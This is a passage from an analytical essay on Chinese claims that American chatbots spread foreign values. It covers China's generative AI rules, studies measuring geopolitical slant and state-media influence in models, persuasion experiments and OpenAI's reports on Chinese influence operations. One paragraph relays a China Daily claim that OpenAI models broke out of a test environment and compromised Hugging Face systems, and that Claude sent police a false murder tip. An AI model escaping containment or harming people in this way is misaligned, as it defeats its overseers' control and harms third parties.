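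An advantage of Zeng's account is that it doesn't assume an American plot, since OpenAI could release a chatbot for ordinary commercial reasons and still frighten Beijing. But the two Chinese anxieties he describes, about ideology and about falling behind in technology, can change independently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, observed that DeepSeek's success gave China's leaders new confidence, and that they encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. If the ideological alarm had come mainly from the fear of falling behind, it should have eased then. Yet Wang Lihong was still accusing foreign countries of value infiltration in September 2026, so a truce in the technology race might not end the ideological dispute.

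A security dilemma also assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. A contributor to China-US Focus disputed this for military AI, writing that neither side wants merely to preserve the status quo. The same doubt applies to ideology. If Washington hoped to change China's political system, Beijing's fear of American chatbots would be a response to a real aim, and reassurance could not remove that fear.

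Before ChatGPT existed, Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Such alarm would be useful to Beijing even if no American product threatened it. But mobilisation and real fear are compatible explanations, because Zeng also thought that China's real anxieties about technology and regime security had encouraged this way of talking.

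### Censorship

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy and civil liberties, treated chatbots in China as a censorship issue. Critics who take this approach see ChatGPT as a problem for Chinese censors because it gives answers they have not approved, whatever values those answers carry. In Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content* (2023), Sarah Cook did not discuss the charge of ideological infiltration, but she warned that even Baidu's censored chatbot might give answers the Party disliked, because it had reportedly learned from global data and a user could ask it to discuss democracy or Xi Jinping from a dissident's point of view. Her warning supports the critics, since a Chinese model with no American owner would then cause the censors the same problem.

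Cook and the Chinese scholars agree that a model reflects the text it learned from, but they disagree about which text to treat as normal and which as distorted. Cook cited a 2021 study by Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang, who compared an algorithm trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with one trained on Baidu's online encyclopedia. The Wikipedia-trained algorithm tended to associate words such as "democracy" with stability, while the Baidu-trained one tended to associate them with chaos. A Chinese official could cite the same result as proof that foreign text carries foreign values.

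Cook's other example is Baidu's image generator, which the company said it had trained on content from around the world. The generator would not produce pictures of Tiananmen Square or of Chinese leaders, and Cook concluded that the developers must have added these restrictions themselves. This supports the scholars' view that whoever controls a model can control its politics, but it also suggests that the national origin of the training data is less decisive, because developers can change what a model produces after training.

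Beijing can reply that China, like every other state, is protecting its own values. Li Yang came close to this reply in China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), arguing that Britain and the United States defend their own surveillance as necessary for national security, and that it is not harmless just because democracies do it. The Loop's *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* noted that ChatGPT censors itself too, most notably on self-harm but also on politics. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, found that Western chatbots were not entirely neutral about China.

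The reply works against anyone who thinks American models have no restrictions or values, but it is less effective against the censorship critique. A user who dislikes OpenAI's restrictions can try another company's model, whereas all chatbots that serve the public in mainland China must follow the same political rules. "Values" also means different things in the two cases. A state can defend its values and still allow people to call for a change of government, but political security in the Chinese sense protects the rule of a particular party.

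### Domestic models and the law

China has responded by developing its own models and regulating what they produce. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), issued by the Cyberspace Administration and six other central bodies on 10 July 2023 and in effect since 15 August of that year. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold core socialist values, a set of twelve that the Party adopted in 2012 and that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism. The same clause forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or undermines national unity. These prohibitions are more specific than the values and easier for a regulator to enforce.

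Several other articles deal with the stages at which, according to the scholars, values enter a model:

- Article 7 tells providers to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data.
- Article 8 requires clear rules and training for the people who label data, who presumably include the raters in human feedback training.
- Article 14 obliges a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
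- Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing of algorithms for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.
- Article 19 lets inspectors demand an account of where the training data came from and how people labelled it, much as Huang and Yao proposed in the same year.

Article 6 encourages Chinese developers to create their own algorithms, software frameworks and chips, and supports shared platforms for training data. Article 20 directs the Cyberspace Administration to have the relevant bodies take technical measures against services offered from abroad that break the rules.

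The duty to uphold socialist values in Article 4 does not prove that Beijing had accepted the bias claim, since a government that cared only about censorship would also have included it. In the official answers to questions about the measures, officials named false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and discrimination as the problems.

Providers must act against users who break the law, but the measures do little about propagandists abroad. Article 2 also exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

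Technical standards specify how companies should carry out these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a 2024 standard that lists more than thirty risks and includes guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history. A national standard followed. In a note to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the translators doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter measures in that document while Chinese companies were competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

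The 2016 Cybersecurity Law now contains the security doctrine, under amendments that the legislature passed in October 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 3, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, cybersecurity work upholds the Party's leadership and implements the holistic approach to national security. Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor in Beijing, explained that internet governance must therefore keep to the correct political direction, opinion guidance and values.

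The amendment also gave the law its first article on AI, which deals more with industry than with ideology. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) described support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, along with ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law covers ideology in its general principles, which apply to AI as they do to everything else online.

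### The same charge against Chinese models

American authors have begun to raise the same concerns about Chinese models that Chinese authors raise about ChatGPT. For example, *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems. They sell these systems at low prices or release them with open weights that anyone can download and run. *Red Lines* warns that widespread adoption embeds Party ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", and that the models' alignment with the Party is deepening with each release.

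The American argument has the same structure as the Chinese one, including the idea that a model can spread values without anyone directing it to. But the Americans can cite a published legal duty, Article 4, while Huang and Yao had no comparable duty to cite for OpenAI. Article 4 does not prove the American argument, because it covers only services for the public in mainland China. A company could train a different version for foreigners, though it may well find one model cheaper than two.

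Western opinion is divided about what to do. In *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House advised Britain not to copy any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI. A ban on open-weight models would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. Chatham House also said that Beijing and Washington were both focusing on who may have AI models rather than on what the models do.

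In October 2026 Phillip Inman took the opposite view in *The Guardian*, urging Britain to reject cheap Chinese AI. According to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *Why nations need to be wary of China's cheap AI* (2026), he worried mainly about data and dependence. DeepSeek's policy for its online chatbot lets the company store personal data in China and disclose it to the authorities, and Inman feared that states relying on Chinese technology would become Beijing's clients. The summary does not mention socialist values or slanted answers.

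Replying to Inman in China Daily, Li Yang accused him of Cold War prejudice and objected to dividing AI into a "virtuous" West and "sinister" others. Li Yang listed recent American failures. In one, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, Anthropic's Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Li Yang also pointed out that organisations can run open Chinese models on their own computers, and suggested that expensive American suppliers benefit when people assume that cheap AI is insecure.

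Running a model locally addresses much of Inman's worry about data, but not the charge in *Red Lines*, because a downloaded model comes with the preferences it acquired in training, although a capable user can train it further. The American failures show that American models can be unsafe, but they don't settle whether Chinese models carry the Party's values. Inman did not call American AI virtuous either, at least in the agency's summary, which says he wanted Britain to "better tame" it.

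Li Yang also asked that concern about AI safety be based on technological evidence, not on where a model comes from. *China Daily* did not meet that standard in February 2023, when it relied on an expert's remark for its own warning about ChatGPT.

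## What the evidence shows about slant, persuasion and misuse

Slant is the easiest of the disputed points to test, because anyone with access to a model can ask it questions and record the answers. Journalists began doing this within three months of ChatGPT's release, and their results did not fit the claim that the chatbot repeats Washington's narratives to Chinese readers.

### The first tests of ChatGPT

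On 24 February 2023, two staff members of the Asia Fact Check Lab each asked ChatGPT the same 14 questions about China in English, in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, for a total of 84 queries. The lab belonged to Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, so one might have expected it to look for Chinese influence.

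Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?* found differences between ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers. In English, ChatGPT called the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 a massacre, while in simplified Chinese it referred to a "political crisis" and gave official casualty figures. Asked whether re-education camps for Uyghurs exist in Xinjiang, it said yes without reservation in English but hedged in three of its four Chinese answers. But the pattern was uneven. The simplified Chinese answers on the camps described forced labour and physical abuse in more detail than the traditional ones, and five of the six answers on the famine of 1959, including the English ones, repeated the government's explanation that natural disasters were partly to blame.

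Two months later, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write news articles advancing seven false stories about China. Macrina Wang (2023), in *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English*, reported that ChatGPT refused six of the seven requests in English but complied with all seven in both simplified and traditional Chinese. One article suggested that American soldiers had brought the COVID-19 virus to Wuhan. The version in traditional characters quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, but NewsGuard could not trace the quotation.

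Wang's test shows what ChatGPT would write on request, not what it would say unasked. The requests she described were all for false stories that favoured Beijing. Without similar requests for false stories against Beijing, the result may only mean that OpenAI's safeguards worked less well in Chinese. Both tests were also small and used a model that is long out of date.

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology put Chinese-language questions to ChatGPT in the same year and concluded, by contrast, that it produced "biased commentary about China" and would not sidestep political questions, according to Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, which retells a *New York Times* report of August 2026. The two sides may not have disagreed much about what ChatGPT wrote, since an answer that calls the existence of the camps controversial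 looks timid to Radio Free Asia and hostile to a Chinese official who denies any controversy.

### Choosing a neutral point

Measuring slant requires a neutral reference point. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Guey, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to build one into the questions. They have since revised the paper to cover five American models, five Chinese and one European, all from 2026. Each model responded in English and Mandarin to statements about seven issues on which the United States and China disagree, producing 19,712 responses in total.

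The researchers were mainly concerned that chatbots tend to agree with whatever a user puts to them, so they presented every statement in two opposing versions. In one pair, the first version was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the strait than to undermine it, and the second was the reverse. They scored each response from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). If *a* and *r* are the scores for the two versions, the model's lean is (*a* + *r*)/2, and half the difference between them measures how readily it agrees. A model that agrees with both versions gets a lean of zero. The European model, Mistral, agreed more than any other but had almost no lean, while the Chinese model Qwen leaned towards China by 0.73.

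The average scores of the American and Chinese models were as follows:

| Subject | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| Dollar dominance and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 |
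| All seven | +0.12 | −0.75 |

All five Chinese models leaned towards China, while some American models leaned towards it and others away. After a correction for the number of tests, only four models, all Chinese, had a statistically significant lean.

The American models' average of 0.12 doesn't quite show that they are neutral. Zero is the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing, and Guey and colleagues also gave a zero to refusals. It is not necessarily the correct answer, since the evidence may support one version of a statement better than the other. The average also depends on the choice of subjects, and would rise to 0.45 without trade and the dollar. A Chinese official who cares most about Taiwan could fairly say that American models favor Washington's position on it.

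The models' answers also depend on the language of the question. All 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. A test in Portuguese produced a shift of only 0.12, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin. If the American models shifted by about the average amount, they scored roughly +0.5 in English and −0.3 in Mandarin, which on this scale means that their Mandarin answers leaned slightly towards Beijing on average.

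Vals AI, a company that tests models, chose a different neutral point for a study of "pro-China lean". *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) counts a response as pro-China if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or takes the side of government authority on a question of what ought to be done. Mixed answers score zero. This definition makes its point of view explicit, but it counts agreement with Beijing as a lean even where Beijing is right, and many Chinese scholars would reject the liberal-democratic standard as the bias they complain of.

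Ozerov asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and let them answer freely. The answers did not always match what the developers' nationality would suggest. Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and added that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. OpenAI's latest image model sometimes used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which response the tester expected. This is a reason for caution about the results of Guey and colleagues, who used fixed options.

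Chen and Sun's finding that ChatGPT repeats three negative narratives about China is compatible with all of this, since a model can repeat them and still give milder answers in Chinese than in English. To settle whether American models are slanted, Chinese and American researchers would have to agree beforehand on the questions and on how to judge the answers. The bias claim would be right about American models if their answers were then harsher on China than on the United States for comparable conduct, in both Chinese and English.

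### State media in the training corpus

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), gives the most thorough explanation of why an American model would be more favorable to Beijing in Chinese. Several of its findings concern training data.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for runs of five words that also occur in material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24 per cent matched. Companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They supplied the first half of distinctive state media phrases, and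 the models completed them correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. This suggests the models had learned from state media material, perhaps from copies on other websites.

To test whether state media in training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an American model that anyone can download, and trained it further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when they asked in Chinese. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). This is much stronger evidence than a survey of answers, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and observed the result. However, the model was small by current standards,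 and commercial developers train on far more text and then use human feedback training.

As expected, commercial models tended to give answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Nine people who compared answers without knowing the original language judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3 per cent of cases. Waight and colleagues also examined 37 countries where one language is dominant and found that models tend to favour a government more in the country's main language when its press is less free.

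The study supports the principle behind the first step of the scholars' argument, that training text shapes a model's politics. It also supports the third step. Brandon Stewart, a co-author, said that a model can "launder" state messages into what sounds like neutral information, because users no longer see who produced them. Huang and Yao said much the same about ChatGPT and American values. But the study weakens the scholars' conclusion from the first step. They feared that a mostly English corpus would bring American views to people who ask in Chinese, yet the Chinese text in these corpora, however small its share, shifts the answers towards Beijing's views. Censorship strengthens this effect by removing much of the competing text.

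However, the finding is only comparative. A Chinese-language answer can be more favourable to the Party than its English counterpart and still be unacceptable to a Chinese censor. Training text may also not fully explain the difference. Some models in Ozerov's tests became more favourable to China when he told them they were working for a company in mainland China rather than the United States. The language of a question may therefore affect a model's answer by indicating who is asking.

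China is already trying to supply more of the text used to train models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released WanJuan, a data set designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values", in Chinese and in languages including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. It resembles the free national corpus that Li Dong proposed as a way of influencing models abroad.

None of these tests isolates the second step, in which an American company decides which answers its model should prefer. OpenAI could let outside researchers question the same model before and after human feedback training. A lean towards the United States that appeared only after this training would point to the company's choices, while one that was already there would point to the corpus.

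### Whether slanted answers change beliefs

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to testing the scholars' fear that users absorb American values without noticing. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

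Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. This suggests that hidden influence is no more dangerous than open persuasion, at least over two months, contrary to what Chinese scholars generally assume. One possible reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had few chances to argue, whereas a model with a slant on many subjects would have more.

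*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed how strong open persuasion can be. Most of the experiments concerned ten British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

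The advantage came from quantity. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. This finding supports the fourth step of the scholars' argument, because it means readers cannot be relied on to reject a bad answer.

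The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. But a chatbot in daily use can repeat its message, so we can infer little about the effect of years of conversations from how quickly the effect of one fades. If the covert effect that Velez and colleagues found kept accumulating at one point every eight weeks, it would exceed six points in a year. Their experiment gives no reason to assume that it would, but it was too short to rule it out.

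Both experiments also used chatbots instructed to persuade, which is a more severe test than an unintended slant. Both measured opinions on particular policies, whereas the Party worries about people losing faith in their political system. People can change their minds about a tax without losing that faith. Evidence about British policy issues is especially hard to apply to Chinese users, who have grown up with different schools and newspapers. They might be quicker to distrust an American product, or more open to arguments they had never heard.

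A better experiment would randomly assign Chinese users to ChatGPT or a Chinese chatbot for a year or more and track their trust in the Party and their beliefs about contested events. It should also record how certain they are, because Huang and colleagues count new doubts as a success for the other side in cognitive confrontation. A widening gap between the groups would support the fourth step, and no gap after several years would count heavily against it.

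### How many people in China could be affected

People in mainland China can reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise their location and make them hard to count. Chen Yixin's figure of more than 500 million users refers to China's own AI products, so it can't be used to estimate how many people there use ChatGPT.

Some people in China do use ChatGPT, since OpenAI has banned accounts that it traced there. But people who get around internet controls can usually also read foreign newspapers and social media. ChatGPT may add little to what they already see, unless it reaches people who would never have looked for foreign news. Reliable evidence would require an anonymous survey asking mainland residents which models they use, how often, and whether they discuss politics with them. If only a few did, the bias claim would describe a minor danger inside China even if it were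 right about the models.

### Operations that use ChatGPT

There is good evidence that propagandists use language models, and many of the documented cases lead back to China. In an early case, an April 2023 *China Daily* video cited ChatGPT in support of the false story about an American laboratory in Kazakhstan. The newspaper was using the chatbot as an authority rather than to produce propaganda in bulk.

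OpenAI has since described larger efforts in its reports on banned accounts. The American public broadcaster KPBS (2025) reported in June that the company had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of which had probably originated in China. One Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write internal documents, and another used it to produce marketing materials for its own services.

The clearest link to the Chinese authorities came in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained effort to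 suppress dissent.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two more groups of accounts, both probably from China. OpenAI's account of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign (2026) describes how one group wrote its requests in simplified Chinese but asked for posts in which supposed Americans of various backgrounds criticised data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* adds that operators invented Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the country. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help with their work reports.

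OpenAI has a stake in how these findings are received, because it presents its products as "democratic AI" and depends on the data centres that the campaign attacked. Outsiders also cannot inspect the private conversations it relies on. But it has been reasonably careful about attribution. When an account in one group was found to have posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, OpenAI said that this was not enough to prove a connection. It can also see the operators' requests and work reports, which are better evidence of intent than the finished posts available to outside analysts.

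Evidence that AI is used for propaganda does not show that the propaganda persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found GPT-4o 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, but social media propaganda consists mostly of single messages. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argued that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared outside them. As one reason, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the number of people who see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is.

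These cases show that the methods Chen Yixin attributed to hostile forces are feasible, but none of them is a foreign operation against China. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that there are no such operations. OpenAI can detect only people who use its own products, and it may be less willing to expose the American government than foreign ones. Foreign propagandists could also run models on their own computers. The Ministry of State Security could make Chen's case much stronger by publishing the accounts and posts it has in mind and its grounds for attributing them. Researchers outside China could then check whether the text came from a language model and who was behind it.
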